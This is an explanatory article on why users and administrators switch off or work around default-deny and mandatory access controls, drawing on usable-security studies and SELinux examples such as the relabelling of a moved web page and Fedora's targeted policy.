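# Why administrators and users circumvent mandatory access control and other default-deny controls

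## What default-deny controls are and the ways people get round them

A default-deny control blocks every action that nobody has expressly allowed. Many firewalls, for example, drop all network traffic except the kinds on a list. Some phones run only programs from the manufacturer's store, and some AI coding agents ask before running a command the user has not approved. Introductions to computer security routinely recommend this approach. People who run or work under these controls still switch them off, weaken them or find another way to get a task done, usually without wishing to cause harm. Circumvention here means any act by a legitimate user, administrator, developer or owner that stops a control from applying.

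### Listing what is allowed

An office door is a default-deny control. It opens for people who have a key and stays shut for everyone else, so nobody has to list the people to keep out. A casino is default-allow, because anyone may come in and gamble except the few people named in its black book. The security writer Schneier uses both examples in *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* and adds that a lock can work with no staff present.

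Part of the case for default-deny on computers is that there are far fewer legitimate programs to allow than malicious ones to block. Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* compares the roughly 75,000 viruses that a typical antivirus package could recognise in 2005 with the about 30 legitimate programs on Ranum's own machine. Maintaining a list of 30 programs is less work than maintaining a list of 75,000 viruses, especially when the virus list grows by hundreds of entries a month.

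The other argument for default-deny concerns mistakes. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it in a 1975 paper, crediting the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier; Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. Anyone who writes a list of permissions or prohibitions will forget something. An omission from a list of permissions makes the system refuse a request it should have granted, and somebody notices quickly. An omission from a list of prohibitions makes the system grant a request it should have refused, and in normal use nobody may ever notice. Bassill, in *Why default deny still fails in practice*, makes the same point about firewalls, where an oversight causes an outage under default-deny but leaves a security hole under default-allow.

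This argument is good, but it also contains the source of the trouble. People find the mistake quickly because they run into it while trying to work.

### Who writes the rules

A control's policy is the set of rules for what it allows. Under discretionary access control (DAC), the owner of a file or program sets the policy for it and can change it at will, as with ordinary Unix file permissions. As defined in *discretionary access control (DAC)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, DAC also lets someone with access pass the information on to others. Under mandatory access control (MAC), a central authority sets the policy and the system enforces it on everyone, including owners. NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)* gives the military example of a person who holds a top-secret document but cannot reclassify it as secret.

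MAC and default-deny are separate ideas. Default-deny blocks any action that no rule mentions, while MAC restricts who may write the rules. The office door is default-deny but discretionary, because the tenant can have another key cut.

MAC is attractive because it restricts even powerful programs. Harada, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TOMOYO Linux* that DAC leaves users with administrative privileges unrestricted, so an attacker who takes over a program running with those privileges can do serious damage. MAC systems in the standard Linux kernel, such as SELinux, can confine that program. Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency (1998) argued in *The Inevitability of Failure* that mainstream operating systems needed mandatory controls partly because discretionary ones depend on every user always being careful.

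Somebody still has to write and correct the policy. Loscocco and colleagues call this person the system security policy administrator, and only this person may change a mandatory policy. "Mandatory" therefore means mandatory for ordinary users and the programs they run. On a personal computer, the user may also be the administrator, who can lift the restriction at will. Loscocco and colleagues thought the control worth having even then, because it protects that person from running hostile software by accident. Removing the administrator's power altogether would make the control harder to switch off, but nobody could then repair a bad rule.

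Administrators can usually weaken or turn off a default-deny control easily. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*, the manual for a widely used commercial version of Linux, describes three states that an administrator can choose among by editing a configuration file or a startup setting and restarting the machine. Enforcing mode, the default, blocks whatever the policy does not allow. Log-only mode, which Red Hat calls "permissive" and which is called complain, audit or report-only in other products, records what would have been blocked but lets it through. In the disabled state, the system loads no policy and records nothing.

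### False denials

A false denial happens when a control blocks a legitimate and necessary action. Default-deny makes some false denials almost inevitable, because the policy has to list every legitimate action in advance and each omission stops somebody's work.

Such a list is hard to get right. In *Mismorphism*, Smith, Koppel and colleagues retell a computer-security veteran's story of asking a roomful of experienced Unix administrators to express a fairly simple organisation in file permissions. Each quickly produced a scheme, and every scheme was wrong. Workers can also misjudge what access they need. At an investment bank that Smith and colleagues describe, employees reviewed their own access rights and gave up those they thought they did not need, then had to ask for them back. Software can draft a policy by recording what a program does, but as Electronic Design's *Don't Do It* warns,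 the record covers only what the program did during the recording. The program may work for weeks and then fail the first time it attempts something new.

Ranum anticipated the objection that no large company can list everything it relies on. He replied that a chief technology officer who has no idea what the company's technology is doing cannot plan for capacity or disasters either. His reply seems right about programs, which a company can count, but is less convincing about the individual files, network ports and directories that a detailed policy has to cover.

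Suppose office staff take 1,000 legitimate actions a day on a system with a default-deny control. Suppose also that the control wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, or five a day, and stops the one real attack that comes each year.

- The operator deals with 5 false denials a day, or 1,825 a year.
- Of the year's 1,826 denials, one is the attack. That is about 0.05%.
- For false denials to be as rare as attacks, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 365,000.

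The one useful denial may not stand out in the log, because a blocked attack can leave the same kind of entry as a blocked payroll report. If the operator switches the control off, the complaints stop that afternoon. If attacks arrive at random at an average rate of one a year, the chance that none comes in the next 30 days is $e^{-30/365}$, or about 92%. So the operator will most likely see a month with 150 fewer interruptions and no harm, and may reasonably take that as evidence that the decision was right.

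It may still have been a bad decision. If each false denial takes 20 minutes to deal with, the year's compliance cost (the time, effort and lost work that obeying the control demands) is about 608 hours. If the control blocks one attack that year that would have taken 2,000 hours to clean up, it saves more than three times as many hours as it uses. But the operator loses 100 minutes a day and sees the benefit, if at all, as one line in a log.

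The steady 5 a day is a simplification. A false denial should stop recurring once somebody corrects the policy, so the rate ought to fall on a machine with fixed duties. It will rise sharply when new software arrives or people's jobs change. This is why default-deny works well on hotel lobby computers, one of Schneier's examples, where guests need a browser and a few other programs. General office work is much less predictable.

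False denials also differ in how much harm they do. Saltzer and Schroeder treated refusal as a safe outcome. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that this worked because the systems of 1975 guarded information, and a user whose request fails can still see everything that was visible before. Refusal may not be safe when software controls machinery. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, heavy hostile internet traffic cut a heating system off from its remote server, and the heaters restarted repeatedly until the heating failed. Residents had a freezing week before a manual disconnection ended the problem. Massacci notes that things could have been worse if the software had also refused manual access.

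### Five forms of circumvention

Smith and colleagues collected nearly 300 examples of people misunderstanding or working round the rules built into computer systems, from 285 sources including interviews and published accounts. The collection shows the range of methods people use, though it cannot show how common circumvention is. The methods fall into five groups: switching the control off, dropping it to log-only mode, adding an over-broad exception, going round it, and using someone else's authority.

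Switching a control off is the bluntest way around it, since this removes all its protection to fix one false denial. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, cite an online question about a denial on the Apache web server. The top-voted answer was to disable Apache's access control completely.

A control in log-only mode still looks active because its policy is loaded and it logs violations, but it blocks nothing. Administrators have good reason to use this mode temporarily to find out what a new policy would break before they enforce it. It becomes circumvention when someone uses it to stop the denials.

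An exception is a standing or temporary permission that exempts a case from the control. A narrow exception that corrects a mistake in the policy is ordinary maintenance, but a broad one ends the complaint just as well. Shen and colleagues describe Alice, a graduate student volunteer who needs to read the 2021 applications but finds the folder open only to staff. The administrator could write a new rule for the 2021 folder alone, but it is quicker to give Alice access to the folder for all years. A hurried administrator might add her to the staff group, which would also let her see everything else that staff can see. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 38.1% of real-world fixes for access problems introduced a security misconfiguration. In their own trial, with 20 participants and five problems, a tool that laid out the alternative fixes cut the share of insecure ones from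 44.0% to 2.0%. The trial was small and tested the researchers' own tool, but the large drop suggests that many administrators grant too much access because they do not see the narrower option.

Broad exceptions also pile up. Bassill describes firewalls where each new service arrived with a deadline and incomplete documentation, so somebody wrote a rule broad enough to be sure it would work, and nobody narrowed it later. After a year, the policy still begins with "default deny", but the rules that follow let any address on the internet reach many internal machines. Complaints favour broad rules, because a rule that is too tight gets somebody called out to fix it, while users, as Shen and colleagues note, rarely report having too much access.

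In a workaround, people leave the control running and enforcing but get the task done another way. Smith and colleagues report that a trading firm had a filter that inspected outgoing documents. Employees scanned the documents into images and put the images in PDF files, so the filter could not read the text.

Borrowing authority means acting under somebody else's permissions. Smith and colleagues report that employees at one bank routinely logged in as a dead colleague whose account had the right access. A senior professor gave a staff member the password to an account with the National Science Foundation, a US research funder. In such cases the control applies its policy as written but to the wrong person, and the work is logged under the name of somebody who did not do it.

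An auditor can find a disabled control, a log-only setting or a broad exception by checking the configuration. Workarounds and shared passwords don't appear there, so a survey of settings will undercount circumvention.

### Who does it, and how they differ from attackers

Five kinds of people appear again and again, and what they can do depends on where they stand.

- The end user works under the control and normally cannot change it, which leaves workarounds and borrowed logins.
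- The administrator maintains the policy and so can disable the control, set it to log-only or write exceptions. The administrator also receives the complaints.
- The developer writes software that has to run under the control, and can sometimes leave a security check out of the program or turn it off in the code.
- The software vendor sells or publishes that software, and can ship it with broad permissions or instruct customers to relax the control before installing it.
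- The device owner has bought a phone, console or computer whose manufacturer decided what it may run.

Device owners are unusual because their rules are set by a seller, not an employer. Schneier argued in 2011 that makers of phones and game consoles restrict which programs can run mainly to control the market around the device, and present the restriction partly as security. An owner who removes such a restriction may be rejecting its purpose, whereas an office worker who borrows a password usually accepts the purpose of the password rule and wants to finish a task. One person can also hold several of these roles, such as a developer who both owns and administers a laptop.

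Circumvention differs from an attacker's bypass, in which an intruder or a hostile program defeats the control in order to do what the control exists to prevent. The technical act may be identical, since an intruder who has gained administrative rights can edit the same line of the same configuration file. An insider who borrows a colleague's login to steal records also counts as an attacker, though the log alone may not show whether someone borrowed the login to steal or to help. Engineers can close a bypass by repairing the flaw that allowed it, but no such repair stops an administrator who is authorized to change the setting. Circumvention can also make an attack easier. Shen and colleagues observe that people tend to notice excess permissions only after somebody has exploited them.

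## How usable-security research explains circumvention

Usable-security researchers study how people deal with security measures in practice. They have mainly found that most people who break security rules at work are trying to get a job done and mean no harm. They attribute the rule-breaking chiefly to the effort that following the rules takes. Other researchers, who rely on large surveys, give more weight to punishment, awareness and attitudes.

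### Passwords and the vicious circle

The cost of resetting forgotten passwords at a technology company prompted *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), one of the field's early studies. Adams and Sasse collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from that company, and then interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. They wanted to challenge the view that people who break password rules are inherently careless.

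In Adams and Sasse's survey, half the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher. Some users blamed the rules. One wrote each password down because it had to be changed every month. Others numbered a familiar word (name1, name2, name3), but such series are easy to mix up, so people wrote those down too. Forced changes limit how long a stolen password stays useful, but Adams and Sasse concluded that frequent changes made an organisation less secure overall.

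Some rules also clashed with the way people worked. The technology company required individual passwords for teamwork, but its staff wanted shared ones. At the construction firm, by contrast, a department used group passwords even for personal information such as email, and staff emphatically rejected them. Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. When a rule seems senseless, people start to regard other security rules as pointless too. Security staff then take the resulting violations as proof that users cannot be trusted, and bring in stricter rules that demand still more effort.

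Effort was only part of their explanation. Users also knew little about the threats, partly because security departments told them as little as possible. One employee thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess a wife's maiden name, but cracking software finds such passwords quickly. At the construction firm, where protection was weak and the threats were obvious, users took exemplary care of their own passwords. So better information might have helped, in addition to easier rules.

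### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) developed the point about effort into a model. They asked 17 employees of two large commercial organisations why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' reasons concerned the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves, and those they thought it had for the organisation.

The compliance budget is the total burden a person will accept to comply with an employer's demands. Each security task uses up some of it. People generally comply until the budget runs out, then start to drop tasks, including some that would be quite bearable alone.

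Sasse says in the lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the burden people perceive in a security measure matters more than the time it takes. That burden includes mental effort, delay, and the trouble of restarting an interrupted task. It can also be social. In a doctoral thesis on "shadow security", Kirlappos (2016) cites earlier work on employees who fear that refusing to share a password will make them look paranoid or unhelpful. People may also put up with less when a deadline is close.

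Here is an example with invented numbers. An employee will put up with 30 minutes of security work a day, and has three regular tasks:

- logging in to several systems, 10 minutes;
- using a slow encrypted drive to move files, 8 minutes;
- getting blocked email attachments through an approved channel, 7 minutes.

The employee spends 25 minutes a day on security measures and complies with them. The company then adds an access request form that takes 9 minutes a day, bringing the total to 34. The systems enforce the logins and the form, but not the use of the encrypted drive, so the employee switches to an ordinary memory stick and reduces the total to 26. A rule meant to tighten access has led to unencrypted files, even though the drive is no slower and no less secure than before.

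If a deadline cuts the budget to 15 minutes, even the logins and the drive together exceed it. False denials are especially awkward in this model because they are unpredictable. One that takes 20 minutes to resolve would use up two-thirds of a normal day's budget.

Seventeen interviews suggest that the burdens of compliance add up, but they don't measure how large an employee's budget is. The model is also hard to disprove, because a researcher can always say afterwards that an employee who stopped complying had run out of budget. A proper test would estimate the limit first, then add demands and check whether compliance fell where the model predicted. Laboratory studies mentioned as under way in Sasse's slides would be a first step, since they were meant to measure perceived effort and disruption with a workload questionnaire.

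People also don't calculate as exactly as the example implies. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) proposes the term "bounded security decision-making" for how busy staff choose. They quickly judge the drawbacks and risks, often by rule of thumb, and settle for something good enough. On this view, training and task design both matter, because an employee may not know what the secure choice is.

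### When ignoring security advice is rational

The budget describes how much effort people will put up with, but not whether they are right to refuse more. Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that they often are. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. The average loss is a tenth of an hour per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes every user longer than that each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

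Herley applies the same reasoning to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. An earlier estimate put direct US losses at $60 million a year. That is 33 cents for each of about 180 million adults online, or less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage of the time. If each of them spent one minute a day checking web addresses, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the cost would be $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses.

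The general condition is that advice is worth following only if

$$\Delta\text{Cost} < \Delta p \cdot H$$

where $\Delta\text{Cost}$ is the added effort, $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the yearly chance of becoming a victim, and $H$ is the harm a victim suffers. Security experts tend to look at $H$, the worst case, while users respond to the average. With the phishing rate Herley uses, 0.37% of users a year, the worst case is about 270 times the average. Herley also thinks experts ask for too much because they treat users' time as free. Each piece of advice may do some good, but nobody adds up the total.

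The arithmetic is persuasive for new advice to consumers, but it does not apply to every precaution. The $60 million is what phishing cost while people were already taking some care, so further care could save at most that amount. Losses might rise well above it if everyone stopped being careful. Herley admits that good data on the frequency and severity of attacks are scarce. Users may also misjudge some risks, as the maiden-name example suggests.

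At work, the effort and the benefits also fall on different people. Herley's bank customers mostly got their money back, so they had little to gain from extra effort. An employee who breaks a rule saves time, while the employer bears most of the risk. The control in the previous section's office example passed Herley's test for the business as a whole, yet its operator could reasonably want it removed. Circumvention can therefore be rational for an individual but bad for the organisation, so frequent circumvention does not by itself show that a control is not worth having.

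### Three causes, and the protections staff invent

*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) identifies three causes of non-compliance from a large set of interviews at one multinational: lack of awareness, the high burden of complying, and rules that are impossible to follow.

Lack of awareness includes not knowing the policy and misjudging the risk. Some employees wrongly thought that deleting files from a memory stick made them unrecoverable, or that a Windows password protected the data on a lost laptop.

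To study burdensome controls, the researchers also ran a survey with 1,256 responses. In one scenario, a team had to share a large number of files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission to open them, and arranging access would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the team's mailing list. The same people rated this the second most risky of the four options. Better training on risk would probably not have changed their minds, since they already knew it was risky. In their comments, most described the harm from missing the deadline as certain and the harm from a security breach as only possible.

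In the third group of cases, employees could not have followed the rule however hard they tried. The company issued encrypted drives that were too small for the files people needed to move, and some staff had no space left on the network. Employees believed the company would rather they broke the rule than let work stop, and managers who answered the survey gave similar responses.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, then looked more closely at what people did after they had decided not to comply. They analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each with staff in the US and UK, from customer service and finance to network maintenance. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. Many of them broke the rules anyway:

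| What participants described | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| A security measure blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rule slowed their work | 47 |
| They got round a block with an unapproved practice | 43 |
| They devised their own solution because IT support was slow | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords they rarely used | 37 |
| Staff used colleagues' accounts because access took too long to arrange | 13 |
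| They kept local copies of files because the remote connection was poor | 12 |

The cases of blocked work and slow access most closely resemble default-deny. One participant described a new team member who waited about four months for access and used other people's logins in the meantime. Another had learned to ask outside senders to change a file's extension so that it would get through the email filter.

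People who broke a rule often added some protection of their own. One person copied files to an unencrypted USB stick because it was quicker, then deleted them from the stick. Others wrote passwords on paper but took care of the paper. Kirlappos and colleagues call these substitutes "shadow security", by analogy with shadow IT, the use of software, devices or services for work without the employer's approval. Some staff who break a rule are still trying to achieve its purpose, which the usual division into those who comply and those who do not overlooks.

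The workarounds employees devise may still be insecure. Someone who finds a USB stick may be able to recover files deleted from it, even though the employee feels safe. Teams also develop different habits, since 57 participants said they learned about security through their manager or colleagues. All three managers in the study said they had received no security training. Security staff may be unaware of these practices. Eight participants felt that their reports of problems had gone unnoticed, and a lack of complaints can mean that people have found a workaround.

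A follow-up paper, *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015), reports further examples of this pattern from interviews in a second organisation. A different research group reached a similar view of motives. *Circumvention of Security* (Blythe, Koppel and Smith, 2013) rejects the textbook assumption that only bad people break the rules, noting that good people trying to do their jobs break them too. *Science of Human Circumvention of Security* (Xie, Blythe and colleagues, 2015) disputes further assumptions, including that circumvention is rare, that it reflects laziness or lack of training, and that technology solves it.

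Smith and colleagues trace the problem to mismorphism, a structural mismatch between the rules in the computer, the real situation, and people's understanding of either. For example, the colleagues of the new team member who waited four months knew he was doing the job, but the access system still treated him as an outsider. Mismorphism helps explain why people sometimes cannot comply, and the compliance budget explains why they give up on rules they could follow.

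*Beyond the Office Walls* (Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub, 2024) reports interviews with 20 people, 11 fully remote and 9 who split their time between home and office. These workers had their own ideas about security, formed by past incidents, outside advice and the services they used. They compared those ideas with their employer's rules, and the degree of agreement helped determine whether they complied, ignored the rule or substituted a practice of their own. Under the budget model, a rule that takes little effort to follow should cause little trouble, but the findings suggest that people may also replace such a rule if they think it is wrong. The study did not measure a compliance threshold, so it suggests a revision to the model but does not test it.

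### Sanctions, awareness and attitudes

Many information-systems researchers start instead from deterrence theory or one of two other popular theories. Deterrence theory holds that people obey when they expect punishment to be severe, certain and swift. The other two focus on attitudes, the expectations of colleagues, how serious a threat seems, and whether people feel able to do what the policy asks. Researchers usually test these ideas with questionnaires, which can reach far more people than interviews and let them compare the factors statistically.

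The best evidence on deterrence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One found that sanctions affect behaviour overall, but that the effect depends on context. Another found medium effect sizes, between 0.30 and 0.50, for both certainty of detection and severity of punishment. A third found no notable effect. Results from individual studies also vary. *Do it or else*, a study of an organisation with a strong security programme, found that employees who expected harsher sanctions had stronger intentions to comply, but that the perceived likelihood of a sanction made no significant difference.

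*Unpacking security policy compliance* (Blythe, Coventry and Little, 2015), a review of earlier research, found that compliance was consistently linked to confidence in one's own ability, the behaviour and expectations of colleagues, and a favourable attitude. Some surveys found that people complied less when they thought compliance was costly, but another found no relationship. These mixed results do not fit well with the compliance budget, which treats cost as central.

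One possible reason is that such surveys treat compliance as a single behaviour. A policy covers many things, and John Blythe and colleagues point out that one respondent may be thinking of passwords while another is thinking of software updates. The burden of complying could matter a great deal for an encrypted drive and hardly at all for locking a screen, and a question about "the policy" would not separate the two cases. The same problem affects the evidence on sanctions and attitudes. *Variables influencing information security*, a review of 29 studies and more than 60 variables, found that each variable accounts for only a small part of the variation in people's behaviour.

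Usable-security researchers doubt that sanctions are practical. Kirlappos and colleagues (2013) mention a company that publicly threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its principal security rules. To carry out the threat, it would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month. This is strong evidence that unenforced threats do not work, but weaker evidence against moderate penalties that people expect to face. They accept that compliance improves a little when detection is likely, but argue that monitoring is expensive and that heavy enforcement makes staff less willing to report problems.

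The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Sasse's list of costs includes the risk of sanctions, so a credible penalty could persuade an employee to keep using a slow encrypted drive. It would do little for an employee whose drive is too small for the file, who can only miss the deadline or break the rule and hide it. The explanations lead to different remedies, so an organisation has to find out which of the three causes it faces before choosing one. Similarly, Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) urge deterrence researchers to examine the theory's basic assumptions and adapt it to particular settings.

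### What interviews and questionnaires miss

People who tell interviewers why they broke a rule have an interest in giving respectable reasons, and an employee can easily say that the system made a shortcut necessary. The same interest may have affected how many people said they protect information (108 out of 118), since they were talking to researchers their employer had let in.

Those 118 participants were also volunteers. The company advertised the study in its newsletter, the head of information security encouraged people to take part and promised not to follow up on individuals, and each participant received about $40. Someone who stole data or did not care about security would have had little reason to reply. The study shows that well-meaning circumvention exists and what forms it takes, but it cannot establish what share of all circumvention is well-meaning.

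The numbers in the table above are more safely treated as counts of mentions, which could understate how common each practice was. The 2013 paper reports that 50% of employees shared passwords to give colleagues quick access. In the 2014 analysis, which drew on the same programme of interviews, only 13 people (11%) mentioned using colleagues' accounts for this reason. The categories are not identical, and participants in a loosely structured interview do not all discuss the same things.

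Another weakness of questionnaires is that most ask what people intend to do. John Blythe and colleagues cite research in which intention accounted for only about a third of the variation in behaviour. If expected sanctions correlate at 0.4 with intention, the middle of the range in the more favourable meta-analysis, they would account for 16% of the variation in intention. If they affect behaviour only through intention, they would account for only about 5% of the variation in behaviour.

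Researchers can reduce some of these problems. Alromaih and colleagues asked sensitive questions indirectly, so that participants could answer from another person's point of view. In *Ethnography of Computer Security*, Jim Blythe, Koppel and colleagues recommend following people as they work, particularly in hospitals. System logs would help too, although they do not record motives.

### Administrators and end users

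Most of this research is about people who work under a control they cannot change, and much less of it is about the administrators who can change it. The multinational's interviewees included IT and network staff, but Kirlappos and colleagues (2014) counted their answers together with everyone else's.

Some researchers do compare security staff with other employees. In *Information Security & People*, Pham, Pham and colleagues (2017) asked end users and security experts or managers about risk, the cost of compliance, formal compliance evaluation, confidence in their own ability, and social influences. Such a comparison can reveal where the people who write the rules misunderstand those who follow them. It provides little evidence about what an administrator does when a control breaks an important service and users complain. The small trial by Shen and colleagues, described in the previous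 section, is closer to that situation because participants had to repair access problems themselves.

The three causes probably take a different form for administrators. An administrator is more likely than an office worker to know why a control exists, but may not know how to write the narrow rule that would fix a false denial. Administrators are less often unable to comply, because they can correct the policy. But complying can take them much more work, because they also have to deal with other people's problems.

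In another invented example, fifty employees each meet one false denial every ten working days. Each loses little time and might stay well within their compliance budget. Their administrator receives five requests a day and spends 20 minutes on each, or 100 minutes in total. If the administrator's limit is an hour a day, they switch the control to log-only mode, and all fifty employees lose its protection even though none had reached their own limit.

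## SELinux: why administrators and software vendors turn it off

The US National Security Agency developed Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a mandatory access control system in the standard Linux kernel. Red Hat's version of Linux turns it on by default, and Android phones also use it. Administrators have been turning it off since at least 2004, and some commercial software vendors require their customers to do so. Both groups have practical reasons, most of which come from how SELinux decides what to block.

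### Labels, types and domains

SELinux gives a label to every file and every process (a running program). According to Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*, the main parts of a label are a user, a role, a type and a security level, but most rules use only the type. For example, the Apache web server runs with the type `httpd_t`, and the files in its usual web directory have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. A process's type is also called its domain.

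Each rule in the policy lets a domain do particular things to a type. One rule lets `httpd_t` read `httpd_sys_content_t`, so Apache can serve web pages. No rule lets `httpd_t` read the files of MariaDB, a database program that often runs on the same machine, so SELinux blocks Apache from reading them. The kernel checks ordinary Unix permissions first and checks the SELinux policy only if those permissions allow the action, so SELinux can only restrict access further.

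If an intruder takes control of Apache, SELinux's default policy lets them access the web pages but not the database files or users' home directories.

### A web page that will not load

Suppose a user writes a web page in a home directory, and an administrator moves it to the web directory. Red Hat's *Moving Files and Directories* works through this case. A file created in the web directory takes the web type automatically, but a moved file keeps its old type, which here is `user_home_t`. The page then fails in four steps:

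1. A visitor requests the page, and Apache tries to open the file.
2. The kernel checks the ordinary permissions. Everyone may read the file, so the check succeeds.
3. The kernel looks for a rule that lets `httpd_t` read `user_home_t`. The default policy has none.
4. The kernel refuses and logs the denial, and the visitor gets an error.

The file is now in the right directory, and its permissions let everyone read it, but the web server cannot open it. An ordinary directory listing does not show labels, so nothing looks wrong. Copying the file instead of moving it would have created a new file with the right type, and the page would have loaded.

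The audit log entry for a denial gives the blocked action, the program, and the types of the process and the file, but finding that entry can take several attempts. *Troubleshooting Problems Related to SELinux*, a guide for Fedora Linux by McCabe, Walker and Boy, tells administrators to search the audit log, then two other logs. The policy deliberately keeps some denials out of the logs, so the next step is to turn off that suppression and repeat the action. If there is still no entry, the administrator should put the whole system in log-only mode and try again. If the action still fails, something other than SELinux is causing the problem.

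That last test is sound, but an administrator who gets that far has a working website and a repair still to do.

This is a false denial, because the administrator wanted the public to read the page. The denial was correct according to the file's label, since a web server should not read private files. McCabe and colleagues describe most SELinux denials as signs of misconfiguration, which is true in a sense. If an administrator keeps a website in an unusual directory or runs Apache on an unusual network port, SELinux will block it even if Apache's own settings are right. The administrator has to record the same decision in both Apache's settings and SELinux's, and many know about only one of them.

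### Six ways to fix it

The administrator can get the page to load in at least six ways.

| Fix | Work | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the file | One command, after finding the wrong label | Only the page itself |
| Turn on a switch built into the policy | One command, after finding a suitable switch | A whole category of access for Apache, such as users' home files |
| Write a new rule | Several commands, and some skill to check the result | Every file of that type, as far as other controls allow |
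| Make Apache's domain log-only | One command | Everything SELinux had kept from Apache; other programs stay confined |
| Make the whole system log-only | One command, or an edited setting to make it last | Everything SELinux had kept from any program |
| Disable SELinux | An edited setting and a restart | The same, with no log of violations and no labels on new files |

Relabelling is the right repair here because it resets the file to the type that the policy expects in that directory. But the administrator must first find the denial, understand both types and see which one is wrong. Putting the whole system in log-only mode takes no more typing and requires much less knowledge, because it removes any SELinux denial without a diagnosis.

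The tool audit2allow turns logged denials into rules, but these may be broader than they look. Permission to read `user_home_t` applies to every file of that type, not just to one page, although ordinary permissions and separate rules for directories may still keep Apache away from some of those files. Before using audit2allow, McCabe and colleagues recommend checking the labels, then checking whether the service runs in a way that SELinux has not been configured for. A new rule makes sense when the policy is out of date, such as when a new version of a database does something the old version did not.

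Writing rules also tempts people to turn off enforcement. A program may halt at the first denial, so the administrator adds a rule, runs the program again and meets the next denial. In log-only mode, the program keeps running, so a single run logs all the violations.

Disabling SELinux is the hardest choice to reverse. Files created while it is off have no labels, and Red Hat warns that the machine may not start if the administrator goes straight back to enforcing mode. To turn SELinux back on safely, the administrator has to restart in log-only mode, check for denials and relabel the whole file system. Someone who disabled it to fix one web page may put that work off for years.

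### Writing a policy from scratch

Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, tested whether people could write such policies themselves. They recruited mainly IT students and members of a Linux user group and a security association, and 39 people finished. Each participant used three systems in random order: SELinux, AppArmor and the researchers' own FBAC-LSM. AppArmor is a simpler mandatory control that identifies files by their location, so the moved web page would probably have loaded under it, because only the page's new location would have counted. In FBAC-LSM, the user picks broad functions such as "web browser" or "game".

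After watching a demonstration of each system, participants used it to confine the Opera web browser and a Tetris-like game that the researchers had altered to act like malware.

| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Participants with an enforced policy for Opera | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
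| Enforced policies that let Opera run | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
| Average time spent, in minutes | 45 | 29 | 40 |

Only 3 of 31 SELinux users, about 10%, ended up with a browser that was both confined and usable, compared with 37% for AppArmor and 87% for FBAC-LSM. The 10% overstates SELinux's success rate because it leaves out eight machines that would not start afterwards. Seven of those froze with an SELinux message, apparently because of rules the participants had written.

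Thirteen participants, three with SELinux and ten with AppArmor, wrote a policy for Opera but left it in log-only mode. Schreuders and colleagues think many of them did not realise this. SELinux's tools started every new policy in that mode, and the user had to edit a file by hand to enforce the policy.

AppArmor was quicker partly because some participants clicked "Allow" on each proposed rule as fast as they could. The malicious game could read the system's file of hashed passwords on 28 of the 38 AppArmor machines, though 11 of the 38 had no enforced policy for the game. Some security professionals and Linux administrators were among the participants who missed the suspicious requests.

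The researchers had trouble with SELinux too. Its existing rules for the game conflicted with any new policy, and the error message was so obscure that they missed it during set-up and a pilot study. They had to discard 22 participants' SELinux results for the game.

The comparison may be biased toward the winning system, because Schreuders and colleagues designed it and chose the tasks, although they hid their connection to it from participants. A mistake in that system's ready-made "web browser" function also let Opera read another browser's private files on 38 of 39 machines. The SELinux tools came from Fedora 11, released in 2009, and may have improved since.

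A bigger limitation is that the study is about writing a policy, while most administrators use the one that comes with their version of Linux and only have to repair it. The study provides no evidence on how often a shipped policy blocks legitimate work, but it suggests how badly things can go when somebody has to confine a program that the shipped policy does not cover.

### How Fedora narrowed its policy

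Experts also struggled to write a policy that worked for everyone. In 2004 Fedora, the community version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors, tried a "strict" policy from the National Security Agency that covered the whole system. That September, Red Hat's Daniel Walsh (2004) explained in *What is SELinux targeted policy?* that the trial had exposed hundreds of problems in the policy, and that users who had customised their machines in unexpected ways had run into conflicts.

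Many people turned SELinux off. Walsh's colleague Colin Walters talked to people around the office and reported in *please try SELinux again* (2004) that a high percentage of Fedora's own developers seemed to have disabled it during the test. These developers presumably knew what SELinux was for.

Fedora responded with a "targeted" policy that restricts a few system services and leaves most other programs unconfined. Unconfined programs still have to obey ordinary Unix permissions. According to Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux*, the restricted services included Apache and programs that handle network addresses and system logs. SELinux had been optional in Fedora Core 2, and the narrower policy allowed Fedora to turn SELinux on by default in Core 3. The strict policy remained available to anyone who wanted it (Edge, 2004).

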